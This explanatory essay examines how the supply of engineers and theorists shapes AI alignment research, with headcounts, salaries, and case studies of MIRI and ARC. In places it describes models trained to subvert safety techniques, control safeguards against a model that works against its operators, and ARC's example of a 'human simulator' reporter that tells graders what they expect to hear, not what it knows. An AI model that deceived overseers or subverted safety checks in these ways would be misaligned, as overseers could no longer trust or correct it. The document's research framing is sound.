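# How the supply of engineers and theorists shapes AI alignment research

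## The two kinds of alignment researcher and where they work

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what the people who build and use them intend, including in situations nobody foresaw and on tasks too hard for a person to check. A few hundred people research alignment full time, at AI companies, non-profit institutes, university groups and a few government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

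Alignment research includes empirical and theoretical work. *Empirical work* consists of experiments on existing machine-learning models, in which someone trains or prompts a model, measures how it behaves, changes something and measures again. *Theoretical work* mainly produces definitions, proofs or conceptual arguments. A research programme can grow only if it finds people able to do the kind of work it needs, and a common view in the field is that engineers are plentiful while theorists are scarce. Whether that view is right depends on what each job demands, how many people hold it now and what other jobs those people could take.

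### A working week in each job

Job advertisements give a fair picture of the empirical side. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists sample projects in its advertisement for *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. One is to train a language model to subvert Anthropic's own safety techniques and see how well it succeeds. The person on that project might well be a research engineer, who builds the software and runs the experiments that research needs. She might write a script on Monday to generate training examples, start a training run that evening, find on Tuesday that half the examples were malformed, and have a graph to show her colleagues by Friday.

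Anthropic asks for significant engineering experience but only "some familiarity" with safety research. It prefers candidates who know reinforcement learning (training a model by reward) and Kubernetes, software that distributes jobs across a cluster of machines. It also wants people who would rather work on quick joint projects than long solo ones.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley, hires theorists. It wants to find training objectives that would lead an AI system to report honestly what it believes. *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* (2023) describes its main approach, which is to develop a theory of "formal heuristic arguments". These are arguments about a neural network's behaviour that a machine could verify, as it can a formal proof, but that would remain open to revision. The explanations researchers currently give of a network's inner workings are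 also uncertain, but a human has to judge them. Some of the problems that come up in this research are pure mathematics, such as questions about filling in the missing entries of a matrix. Others have no exact statement yet, and finding one is part of the work.

In 2023, a member of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) theory team mostly worked alone on part of a problem and met with an adviser perhaps twice a week. The team often used a weekly group meeting to discuss what to work on next. In 2025, ARC said in *Researcher (expression of interest)* that a typical researcher spends about 25% of their time collaborating.

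A theorist's week can end without a result. A theorist can also spend a month on a lemma and discover that it is false, or that it is true but doesn't help. In 2023, ARC had been working mainly on heuristic arguments for about a year. In 2025, it was still working on them and had produced several papers, but it had not yet found the training objective it originally set out to find.

The slow pace of theoretical work makes theorists harder to test than engineers. Anthropic conducts all interviews for its post in Python. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses some mix of a code screen, take-home work tests, technical interviews and a trial in its office. Candidates do a small piece of the real job, and the employer can see fairly quickly whether the code runs and the analysis makes sense. ARC gives candidates a three-hour set of mathematics and computer-science puzzles, followed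 by a day of interviews, but solving puzzles that someone else has posed is only part of a theorist's job. So unless candidates already have a clear research record, ARC first takes them on as visitors for one to three months. This takes a lot of effort for a team with four permanent members, and ARC expects to invite only about a third to a half of its visitors to join full time.

The two jobs overlap. By 2025 ARC had opened a second hiring stream for people with some theory and some machine-learning experience. MATS, a fellowship for new alignment researchers, uses different categories in its employer surveys, including "Iterators", who run experiments quickly, and "Connectors", who link concepts to experiments.

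### The main agendas

In alignment research, an *agenda* is a research programme with its own problem, methods and people. Shallow Review, a yearly survey of technical safety research, sorted the work of the year to November 2025 into about 70 agendas. Its *Methodology* acknowledges that the borders are loose, because an agenda can be held together by a common method, a common aim, or just a leader and the people around him.

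Most of the large agendas are empirical. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to keep models helpful and honest once the models surpass the people supervising them. AI control is the design of safeguards that hold even if a model works against its operators. In alignment stress-testing, researchers deliberately build misaligned models to learn how such failures arise. Evaluations, or "evals", measure what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Researchers in automated alignment research try to build AI systems that can take over some of the work.

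Theoretical work includes agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what goals, beliefs and agency are, whose findings are meant to hold for any AI design. ARC's work on heuristic arguments is a separate theoretical programme. Singular learning theory, founded by Sumio Watanabe, is a branch of mathematical statistics that uses algebraic geometry to describe how models such as neural networks learn. It is hard to classify as either theoretical or experimental because the alignment researchers who use it also run experiments.

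### How many people do each

The most complete recent head count is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). McAleese listed the technical AI safety organisations he knew of and estimated how many full-time equivalents (FTE, one person's full working time) each employed. His total was 604 active FTE in 2025, about double his estimate of 300 for 2022. The exponential curve he fitted to his yearly totals rises 21% a year. Another 500 or so people work on AI policy, governance and advocacy.

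Adding up the active rows of his table by category gives this mix:

| Category | Groups | FTE | Share of 604 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical | 15 | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 10 | 122 | 20% |
| Evals | 3 | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of large language models | 14 | 82 | 14% |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 3 | 29 | 5% |
| AI security | 5 | 21 | 3% |
| AI control | 2 | 11 | 2% |
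| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 1% |
| Theoretical AI safety research | 1 | 4 | 1% |
| All others | 10 | 37 | 6% |

According to McAleese, the miscellaneous category is mostly empirical work that covers several topics at once. The three agent-foundations groups are CORAL with 2 FTE, Dovetail Research with 5 and Orthogonal with 1. ARC, with 4, is the only group under "theoretical". Together, these four groups have 12 FTE, or 2% of the field. This total excludes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for years the best-known employer of such researchers, because McAleese marks its research team as closed in 2024.

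The figure could arguably be higher. McAleese classifies Timaeus (8 FTE), which works on singular learning theory, and Simplex (2) under interpretability, but both are heavily mathematical. Including them brings the total to 22, or 3.6%. A more generous count could also include Vincent Conitzer's group on multi-agent alignment (8), the interdisciplinary groups PIBBSS and ACS (5 each) and the independent researcher Stephen Byrnes (1), but the share would still be just under 7%.

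These numbers are approximate. McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published output, then made "an intuitive guess". Some readers thought his figures for the big laboratories (40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI) were much too low, and one put DeepMind's safety team alone at more than 40. McAleese conceded that he might be missing many staff who work on safety only some of the time. The table's printed total of 645 is left over from an earlier version that listed one organisation twice. The rows add up to 629, and subtracting the 25 FTE at three closed groups leaves the 604.

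Another reader noticed that McAleese always revises his figures for past years upwards, and estimated that he might be undercounting the present by 50 to 100%. If the true total is double and all the missing people are experimenters at large companies, the 12 theorists make up 1% of the field. McAleese may also have missed theorists, since a mathematician who works on alignment in an ordinary university department belongs to no safety organisation and may not be counted. But for the theorists' share to reach 10%, he would have had to miss about 54 of them while finding 12, and to have missed nobody else. Theorists therefore seem to be a small minority even if the count is off by this much, though their exact percentage is uncertain.

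The estimated growth rate of 21% a year is less reliable, because McAleese gave each organisation its present size in every year since its founding. DeepMind, for example, appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010. He agreed with a critic that his figure for 2015, around 50, was too high for this reason. Overstating the early figures lowers the estimated growth rate, so real growth has probably been faster than 21%. The Shallow Review team also puts growth at around 20% a year. Extrapolating 21% growth for one more year would give the field about 730 FTE in 2026.

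### Where else these people could work

Twelve is a tiny number compared with the supply of people with the right degrees. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US government office, surveys everyone who earns a research doctorate at an American university. Its *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate* lists 2,595 recipients in computer and information sciences for 2024, 2,004 in mathematics and statistics, 1,932 in physics and 438 in philosophy. If one in 330 of that year's recipients in mathematics, statistics and physics had gone into theoretical alignment work, the narrow count of theorists would have doubled.

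If theorists are scarce, it must be because too few people with mathematical training both want to do this research and can work independently on problems that nobody has stated properly, not because too few people have the training. The pool is smaller for an agenda that needs a specialism. Only 118 of the physics doctorates were in theoretical and mathematical physics, and 79 of the mathematics doctorates were in algebra and number theory.

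The number of doctorates understates the supply of engineers. Anthropic requires a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, so a good part of the software industry is eligible. The academic pool of engineers is also growing faster than that of theorists. Between 2021 and 2024, yearly doctorates rose by 18% in computing and by 5% in mathematics and statistics. Yearly doctorates in artificial intelligence specifically rose from 167 to 295.

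The median salaries below are what 2024 US doctorate recipients with a firm job expected to earn in a year. They come from NCSES's *Expected Median Salaries for Doctorate Recipients Are Highest in the Industry Sector* and, for non-profit employers, its *Median basic annual salary for research doctorate recipients with definite postgraduation commitments*.

| First job | Computing | Mathematics and statistics | Physical sciences |
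|---|---|---|---|
| Postdoctoral post | $70,000 | $70,000 | $65,000 |
| Other academic post | $100,000 | $68,000 | $65,140 |
| Non-profit organisation | $140,000 | $125,000 | $97,500 |
| Industry or business | $180,000 | $150,000 | $120,000 |

Physics Today's *Business, STEM jobs offer strong starting salaries to new physics PhDs* (2025) reports American Institute of Physics figures for physics PhDs from the classes of 2018 to 2022. Their median starting salary was at least $115,000 in software, data science, engineering and physics, and $132,000 in business.

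Salaries at the top of the market are far above these medians. Jane Street, a trading firm, offers a base salary of $300,000 plus a bonus in its advertisement *Quantitative Researcher*, and requires no background in finance. Its *Machine Learning Researcher* advertisement offers the same base. Anthropic's range for the alignment post is $350,000 to $500,000, up from $315,000 to $340,000 in an earlier copy of the posting. ARC pays most people between $150,000 and $400,000.

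These figures are hard to compare, because the medians are for new PhDs, while the advertised ranges also cover more senior people and exclude Jane Street's bonus and Anthropic's shares. Still, ARC's lowest salary is more than twice what a new mathematician earns as a postdoc, so a theorist choosing between ARC and a university has no financial reason to prefer the university. But ARC has only four permanent posts. A theorist who also programs well may be able to pass Anthropic's or Jane Street's interviews, and then even the upper half of ARC's range only roughly matches what he can get there. Empirical agendas therefore compete with theoretical ones for some of the same people, and they have more money to offer.

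According to NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*, among new mathematics and statistics doctorate recipients who had a US job other than a postdoc, the share going into academia fell from 73% in 2004 to 39% in 2024. Between 2023 and 2024, the share with a firm job or postdoc at graduation fell by 6 percentage points in both mathematics and the physical sciences. More people from these fields are therefore on the open market than before, though the figures don't measure how many would want to work on alignment. Temporary visa holders earned 51% of the mathematics doctorates and 61% of those in computing. ARC and Anthropic both sponsor visas, but a small group that can't do so loses access to a large part of the pool.

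### Posts, candidates and supervision

A simple model helps to sort out what a small head count can mean. Let *P* be the number of funded posts an agenda has open, *C* the number of suitable candidates who would accept one, and *S* the number of newcomers its senior people have time to supervise. Then the number of hires is

*H* = min(*P*, *C*, *S*).

An agenda is *limited by candidates* when *C* is the smallest of the three, so that funded jobs stay empty for lack of suitable people. It is *limited by posts* when *P* is the smallest and suitable people can't find funded jobs. It can also be limited by supervision. An adviser who wants to do her own research can't take on many newcomers if each needs two meetings a week with her, as at ARC in 2023.

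Take two invented institutes that do the same kind of theory. Institute A has money for six posts and can supervise five people, but only two suitable candidates turn up. Institute B can also supervise five and has eight suitable candidates, but a funder has paid for only two posts. Each hires two people. From outside, on a list like McAleese's, they look identical. Now give each of them a grant for four more posts, or else run a training course that supplies each with four more suitable candidates:

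| | Posts | Candidates | Supervision | Hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at the start | 6 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| B at the start | 2 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| A with the grant | 10 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| B with the grant | 6 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| A with the course | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| B with the course | 2 | 12 | 5 | 2 |

The grant doesn't help A, and the course only lengthens the queue for B. Where the remedy works, it adds three hires instead of four, because the institute runs out of supervisors when it reaches five people.

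A head count can't distinguish the two institutes, but other evidence can. A would have vacancies open for months, unspent salary money at the end of the year, and perhaps rising pay offers or a falling hiring standard. B would have turned away finalists it judged good enough, and capable people would be doing the same research unpaid, on short grants or in the evenings after another job. If supervision were the limit, an institute would have both unspent money and good applicants, but its senior staff would say they had no time for anyone new. The clearest test is to change one quantity and see whether hiring changes. If new money brings new hires of the usual quality within a year or so, posts were the limit.

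Application counts and hiring freezes are weaker evidence than they look. A thousand applications may include few people the employer would want, and *C* includes only those people. ARC paused hiring in April 2025, but an institute might do that because it has run out of money, because its staff have no time for newcomers, or because reviewing applications takes more work than the resulting hires justify.

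The model also treats the three quantities as independent, but over several years they affect one another. Most supervisors are earlier hires, so a shortage of candidates now can lead to a shortage of supervision later. Funders may decline to pay for posts they expect to stay empty. Few mathematicians will spend two years preparing for a job that only a dozen people hold, so an agenda that lacked posts for long enough could also run short of candidates.

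## MIRI and ARC: two institutes that hired theorists

For years, a mathematician who wanted a paid job in theoretical alignment research would have applied to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) or, in later years, to ARC. MIRI has since given up most of this work, while ARC plans to expand. Neither has ever employed many theorists, though for different reasons.

### How MIRI looked for people

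Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. Yudkowsky assumed that greater intelligence would bring better morals. He soon decided this was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. According to its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities of people interested in existential risk and clear reasoning. Agent foundations became its main research in 2013. From 2017 to 2020 it put most of its effort into new "engineering-heavy" projects.

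MIRI's recruiting changed along with its research. For agent foundations, it ran a summer fellows programme and held workshops where mathematicians worked on its open problems. Later it added workshops for computer scientists and began looking for engineers. Such workshops are partly job interviews, since the institute can see how someone handles a badly posed question before offering them a post. ARC now does much the same with its visiting researchers.

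MIRI's strategy updates assess its research but contain little about how well its recruiting worked. According to one footnote, MIRI helped set up a shared office for other groups, including Redwood Research, a non-profit that mostly does empirical work. MIRI often told researchers and engineers to apply to Redwood if they didn't obviously fit "the far more unusual and constrained research niches at MIRI". So MIRI was meeting people it thought useful to alignment research but not suited to its own.

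Gillen, in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* (2026), names about ten ideas that came out of MIRI and the people around it. They include logical induction, a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted, and corrigibility, the study of how to build an AI system that lets people correct it. Another is "tiling agents", which shows what MIRI needed its mathematicians to be good at.

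### Trusting a successor

Suppose an AI system controls the sluices of a dam. It opens a sluice only after proving in a formal theory *T* that doing so is safe. *T* contains ordinary arithmetic and a description of the dam. The system could also build a faster successor that follows the same rule. Should it build the successor?

Intuitively the answer is yes, because the successor has the same standards. But the first system acts only on proofs, so it has to prove in *T* that the successor will behave well. The successor is built to find proofs the first system can't, so the first system can't check them one at a time and needs a general argument instead.

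Write *S* for "opening sluice 7 is safe" and □*S* for "*T* proves *S*". The first system knows that its successor will open sluice 7 only if □*S* holds. To conclude that the sluice is then safe to open, it needs

□*S* → *S*,

which means "if *T* proves that sluice 7 is safe, it is safe". Anyone who trusts *T* would accept that. Unfortunately, Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, states that *T* can prove □*S* → *S* only if *T* can already prove *S*.

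The proof is short if one grants Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose *T* proves □*S* → *S*. Make a new theory, *T\**, by adding to *T* the assumption that *S* is false.
2. In *T\**, *S* is false, so □*S* must be false too. That is, *T\** proves that *T* does not prove *S*.
3. If *T* does not prove *S*, then adding "*S* is false" to *T* causes no contradiction. So *T\** has just proved that *T\** is consistent.
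4. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that. So *T\** is inconsistent, which means that *T* plus "*S* is false" leads to a contradiction, and *T* therefore proves *S*.

The dam's first system can therefore justify trusting its successor with sluice 7 in this way only if it can itself prove that sluice 7 is safe. If *T* proved the formula for every possible action, it would also prove that every action is safe, including opening all the sluices at once, which would flood the valley.

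One workaround is to give the successor a weaker theory, which *T* can prove sound. The successor must then give its own successor a still weaker theory. If the first system has ten successively weaker theories to hand down, there can be ten generations of successors, and the last can't approve another. MIRI wanted trust to continue indefinitely, with each agent passing the same safe properties to the next, like identical tiles across a floor.

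Abram Demski, who worked on this problem at MIRI, describes it more broadly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) as the question of when one intelligence can trust another. He tells a reader that copying is the easy part, and that it is hard to trust something at least as intelligent as you are because you can't predict it in detail and have to rely on general principles, such as an understanding of its goals. The same question arises when a person decides whether to trust an AI system.

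A graduate student in logic could follow the proof above in an afternoon, but it only establishes that one natural approach fails. Somebody first had to notice that a vague worry about self-improving machines had this form, and somebody still has to decide what would count as a solution. Perhaps the agent should work with probabilities instead of proofs, or "trust" needs another definition. Experiments can't settle this at this stage. A good programmer who didn't know logic couldn't start on the problem, and many good logicians would lose interest after applying Löb's theorem, because what remains isn't yet a mathematical question.

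### Why MIRI closed the team

MIRI dropped its engineering-heavy projects first. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI with Yudkowsky, wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither of them had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI had sought engineers for that programme. Soares was not referring to the older agent-foundations work, whose team stayed the same size through 2021 and 2022, though MIRI did not try to expand it.

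The team left at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) explained in its newsletter that month that Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and "sponsored" the team, but as AI capabilities advanced they had become "increasingly pessimistic about this type of work yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". The leadership had considered changing the team's focus or letting it become an independent group under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella, funded by earmarked donations, but decided to part ways. Rob Bensinger of MIRI added in the comments that the leaders didn't have enough combined hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though he thought it good that the work existed.

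MIRI had enough money to employ theorists, so a lack of funds doesn't explain the decision. In its end-of-year post, MIRI (2024) expected to finish 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. It had not held a formal fundraiser since 2019. Between 2019 and 2023, its yearly spending ranged from $5.4 million in 2022 to $7.7 million in 2020. MIRI was also hiring at the time, but for communications and a technical governance team.

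The remaining reasons are time, progress and people. MIRI is plainest about the lack of time. When it polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023, their median forecast for artificial general intelligence was nine years and their mean was 14.6 years, with one outlier at 52. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more impressive than some of them expected. The programme's founders had thought it might need several decades, which is longer than the median forecast allowed.

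Lack of progress is partly the same complaint, since research can be too slow only relative to some deadline. But MIRI also judged that the work to date, including its own, had not made much progress "relative to what's required". An employee commenting on MIRI's fundraising appeal (MIRI, 2025) was more positive, calling the agent-foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and crediting it with ideas that became foundational to discussions of agency. These views are compatible, because a team can produce good ideas and still be nowhere near a method for aligning a superhuman system.

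Demski thought that secrecy also slowed MIRI's research significantly, because secretive work lacks the feedback that public work gets. Some at MIRI disagreed. He had done a good deal of secretive research there, and it left him feeling somewhat burned out. If he is right, some of the slowness came from how MIRI organised its researchers, and hiring more of them would not have fixed it.

A lack of people hardly appears among MIRI's stated reasons, except in one unusual form. According to another footnote in the strategy update, Soares and Yudkowsky believe humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They would rather people first enhanced human intelligence, for example by uploading minds to computers, and left alignment to the smarter people who result. On this view nobody alive is qualified, so no workshop or summer programme could relieve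 the shortage. MIRI did not report that it had advertised for agent-foundations researchers after 2020 and found nobody suitable, which is what employers usually mean by a shortage.

Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the new strategy. Lisa Thiergart wrote in the same update that she saw research as the institute's greater advantage in the medium to long term. She wanted it to add empirical staff and keep using its theoretical experience.

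### Where the researchers went

In late summer 2024, Demski had been out of work for just over a month and had found no funding. He had spent much of his working time in the first half of the year on the discussions that led to the closure, and after that on grant applications and job hunting. People inside and outside MIRI had told him to continue roughly the same research. He set up a page on Patreon, a website for small monthly donations, and a reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest level then available to earn a salary.

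Demski was therefore limited by the lack of a post, although he had more than a decade of his field's results to build on, a clear problem, and advice from colleagues to carry on. A supporter of the team commented under MIRI's June newsletter that he was trying to arrange a legal sponsor for the team's members. He thought this would work for most of them, but the group had not yet settled on a leader or an agenda.

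Two years later, in 2026, Gillen announced that he, Demski, Scott Garrabrant (also from the MIRI team), Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni were forming an agent-foundations team at Resolution, a large new non-profit for alignment theory and related experiments. Five people is a large team for a field in which McAleese counted only eight in 2025. One of their first projects, on trust and legitimacy, continues Demski's work on when one agent can trust another. They plan to recruit more experienced researchers soon and junior ones later.

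Gillen expects this work, like most AI safety work, to be of little use if superintelligence arrives soon, and he ranks efforts to delay it above technical research. His view on timing is therefore close to that of MIRI's leaders, but he and his colleagues still think the work is worth continuing, and a funder was willing to pay for the organisation they joined. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (2026) reports that the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

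### Eliciting latent knowledge

ARC uses the term *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) for the problem of getting an AI model to report honestly what it believes. ELK covers only straightforward questions whose answers the model knows.

In one thought experiment, a camera points at a diamond in a vault. A company trains one model, the predictor, to forecast what the camera will show next. To forecast well, the predictor has to track what happens in the vault, including things that people watching the video would miss. The company then trains a second component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?", and people grade its answers.

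The problem is that two different reporters can get a perfect score. A *direct translator* takes the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stayed in the vault | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
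| A thief took it in plain view | Empty stand | No | No |
| A thief took it and put a picture in front of the lens | Diamond | No | Yes |

The first two rows can't distinguish between the reporters. The third could, but the people marking the answers see a diamond in the video. If they include this case in the training data at all, they mark "yes" as correct, and the human simulator scores better.

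ARC works on this problem as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a world in which that strategy would produce the human simulator. The builder might propose to favour simple reporters, on the theory that honest translation is simpler than imitating a person. The breaker then describes a predictor whose concepts are so unlike ours that the rules for translating them are extremely long, while a model of the human stays short. If the builder favours fast reporters instead, the breaker describes a very large predictor in which each human concept depends on a sizeable fraction of the whole, so that translating takes longer than simulating.

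By January 2022 the breaker had found a counterexample to every proposed strategy. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022) lists nine features of such difficult worlds and requires any new strategy to work when all nine are present, or to come with an argument that some of them can't occur. ARC suspected that better training data would never be enough and that a solution would have to use the predictor's internal structure. It acknowledged that its counterexamples might never arise in practice, but it wanted a method that would work in the worst case it could think of.

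### The prize contest

ARC then invited the public to play the builder. A strategy that forced the breaker to find a new counterexample would win at least $5,000. The top prize, $50,000, was for a proposal that ARC had not considered and that either looked promising enough or required a new idea to break. Entries closed on 15 February 2022. ARC encouraged people to ask "dumb" questions, offered feedback on rough outlines where it had time, and was willing to reward ideas it had already thought of. One of the contest's main purposes was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, so it was also a recruiting effort.

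The response was large for such an abstract problem. In the first round, according to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* (2022), 25 people sent 30 distinct proposals, and ARC awarded $70,000. Sam Marks won the biggest prize, $20,000. Holden Karnofsky would have won $15,000 but was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board. ARC received 197 proposals in all. It awarded 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000 and another 24 honourable mentions worth $1,000 each. The awards totalled $274,000, less than one year's pay for a researcher near the top of ARC's range.

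Nobody won the $50,000, but about one proposal in six met ARC's standard within a few weeks. That is evidence against the idea that almost nobody can think usefully about such problems. The standard was lower than the one for a job, however, because an entrant only had to get past a published list of counterexamples once. The contest couldn't test whether someone could decide week after week which questions are worth asking, as a researcher has to.

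One winner, Jacob Hilton, did join the staff. He won $10,000 alone and shared another $5,000 with Holly Mandel, and by the summer of 2023 he was one of ARC's three permanent theorists. It isn't clear that the contest led to his job. According to *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, MATS's page on its mentors from ARC, Hilton has a PhD in set theory and had worked at OpenAI on training from human feedback, among other things, so ARC could well have found him without a prize. If he counts as the contest's only permanent recruit, it produced one hire from 197 proposals, though some entrants may have taken up alignment research elsewhere.

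### Heuristic arguments

None of the entries solved ELK, and ARC turned to the theory of heuristic arguments. It released a paper on the subject, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. The idea in the title is easiest to see with prime numbers.

The frequency of primes can be used to estimate how many pairs of primes below a million differ by two, like 11 and 13. A number near *x* is prime with a frequency of about 1/ln *x*, where ln is the natural logarithm. With no reason to think otherwise, we can assume that whether *n* is prime has no bearing on whether *n* + 2 is. The chance that both are prime is then about 1/(ln *x*)², and summing this over the numbers up to a million gives an estimate of roughly 6,250 pairs.

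But every prime above 2 is odd, so *n* + 2 is odd as well, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to 12,500. A random number has a two-thirds chance of not being divisible by 3, but if *n* is a prime above 3, the chance for *n* + 2 is only one-half. That multiplies the estimate by three-quarters, giving about 9,400. Making the same correction for larger primes brings it to about 8,250, compared with a true count of 8,169.

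Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs, but the argument gives an estimate within about 1% of the right number. The method is to assume independence, then revise the estimate when somebody points out a connection. ARC wants exact rules for this kind of reasoning so that a machine can apply it to the calculations inside a neural network.

During training, the predictor forecasts a diamond on the vault's camera because the diamond is there. When a thief puts a picture in front of the lens, the predictor makes the same forecast for a different reason. If ARC could explain why the predictor makes the forecasts it does in training, it could flag a case that the explanation doesn't cover, even though the video looks normal.

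ARC has not yet reached that point. Paul Christiano, who led ARC in 2023, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 and returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. His *Returning to ARC* (2026) sets out what the programme now depends on. He thinks it very likely that whatever a neural network does has a good explanation in principle. He gives less than even odds to the riskier assumption that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network was. Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach is wrong, he thinks ARC has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

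Christiano argues that work with a 10% chance of success can still be worth doing. He thinks existing alignment methods have a 20 to 30% chance of breaking down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, that they would tend to break down together, and that few people are preparing an alternative. He believes the safety community undervalues this sort of work.

### Whom ARC hires, and how many

By its 2023 hiring round, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had begun to run into concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. It wanted people with a strong background in one of those fields or in physics, and didn't require alignment experience or a research record. ARC's current hiring page lists similar criteria, with machine learning experience as a bonus.

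The people it found fit that description. According to MATS, George Robinson was a doctoral student in algebraic number theory at Oxford before he joined. He has since left and, according to a later MATS profile, was looking to lead a research effort in London on the same agenda.

ARC's team has stayed very small. In mid-2023 it consisted of Christiano, Mark Xu and Hilton, plus zero to three temporary members. McAleese counted four people in 2025. Since Christiano had left by then, at least two people must have joined, but that is very slow growth for an institute that pays well and doesn't ask for alignment experience. ARC also paused hiring in January 2024, expecting to reopen in the second half of the year, and had paused it again by April 2025. During such pauses people could still send in their details, but ARC didn't process them.

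In 2026 Christiano expected ARC to grow rapidly over the next few months. He first advertised for a chief of staff, whose duties include running the hiring process, and an engineer to build tools that let AI models do more of ARC's technical work. A hiring round for researchers was to follow within months. Like MIRI after 2017, ARC was looking for an engineer even though it is devoted to theory.

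### Posts or candidates?

From 2021 onwards, a shortage of positions limited MIRI's agent-foundations research, rather than a shortage of candidates or supervision. MIRI wasn't trying to enlarge the agent-foundations team, so it created effectively no new positions, and in 2024 it abolished the existing ones. Unusually, it had the money to fund more positions. Another $5 million without conditions would probably have paid for more communications and governance staff. Only a donation restricted to agent foundations could have changed the outcome, and MIRI considered such an arrangement and turned it down.

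The answer is less certain for the years before 2021. MIRI's research niches were narrow, which suggests that suitable candidates were rare, and its heavy investment in workshops and fellowships is consistent with that. But MIRI seems to have begun sending people on to Redwood after it stopped trying to expand its team, so this practice doesn't show that good theorists were lacking when MIRI still wanted them.

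ARC is harder to classify because it has not said publicly whether money or candidates hold it back. Its long pauses in hiring count against a simple shortage of candidates, since an employer short of theorists would keep reading applications. The most likely constraint is supervision. Advising newcomers and visitors already took up much of the small team's time, and Christiano's departure removed one of only three permanent members. He has since returned, and ARC expects to grow. This is consistent with a shortage of senior people, but funding for AI safety has expanded at the same time, so it is hard to separate the two causes.

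Resolution hopes to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Its launch announcement in June 2026 named the shortage of experienced researchers who could join founding teams as one of the bottlenecks to spending the money available. Resolution admitted that it might worsen the shortage by recruiting the same people as everyone else, and it had no plans then to take on beginners who need a lot of mentoring. A mathematician who has just finished a doctorate could therefore get no offer even though the field is short of theorists. Coefficient Giving seems to have allowed for the possibility that Resolution won't find the right people, since $52 million of its $160 million grant depends on conditions that include success in hiring.

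## The shortage of engineers in 2021 and the courses that trained them

MIRI was no longer trying to add theorists in November 2021, when Anthropic engineer Andy Jones wrote in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* that a shortage of engineers was limiting his company's safety work. Anthropic also wanted more researchers, but it needed engineers most, and several other safety groups had told Jones that they did too.

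### Why language models needed engineers

Jones traced the shortage to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in May 2020. Until then, people who worried about advanced AI could only predict what might go wrong. GPT-3 was far weaker than the systems they feared, but it might already have some of the same faults, so researchers could look for a fault, try a remedy and measure the result.

Jones estimated that experiments like these take hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of code. A large model doesn't fit on one processor, so someone has to divide it among many, keep them exchanging numbers at every step of training, and restart the run when a machine fails. Few people in AI safety had learned to manage projects of that size.

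Jones also thought good engineers were ruling themselves out. They expected researchers to write the interesting prototypes and leave engineers to tidy them up, so they applied for research posts, where employers judged them on their weaker skills. But by 2021 even a prototype needed serious engineering. One of the purest researchers at Anthropic had spent a week rewriting a protocol that programs use to call one another.

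Jones suggested that readers ask themselves whether, with a few weeks' work, they could add a feature to a major machine-learning library or fix a serious bug in one. One such library is PyTorch, which researchers use to build and train neural networks. An engineer fixing a PyTorch function that gives wrong answers for tables of an unusual shape, for example, would have to find the fault in a huge body of other people's code and work out why they wrote it that way. She would also have to convince the maintainers that her repair doesn't break programs that rely on the old behaviour. Very little of this work involves machine-learning theory. Jones chose the test because it resembled his and his colleagues' daily work.

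Jones told readers to apply if they could already pass, and asked the others whether they could get there in a month or two. When a developer with almost no machine learning experience asked how far off they were, Jones guessed a few months of full-time study, provided they knew multivariable calculus, linear algebra and probability. Without the mathematics it would take longer, but he couldn't say how much. Both estimates are for people who can already engineer. Jones had meant to write a companion piece on how to become good enough to pass, but found the subject much harder than he expected.

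One reader was puzzled that Anthropic could be short of candidates, because most of the people at effective altruism meetups near San Francisco and in Boston seemed to be software engineers. Jones replied that many didn't know they were wanted, that many lacked experience with numerical and distributed systems, and that Anthropic was looking for "very, very good software engineers". He admitted that Anthropic also lost some candidates because it wanted staff in San Francisco for at least a quarter of each month.

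Dan Valentine was one of the programmers whose experience didn't match what safety groups needed. He worked on a consumer product and spent much of his time discussing plans with product managers. He observed that safety groups mostly seemed to need machine-learning engineers or people who could set up infrastructure and distributed systems. He later went through MATS and now works on alignment at Anthropic, according to MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*.

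### What the courses taught

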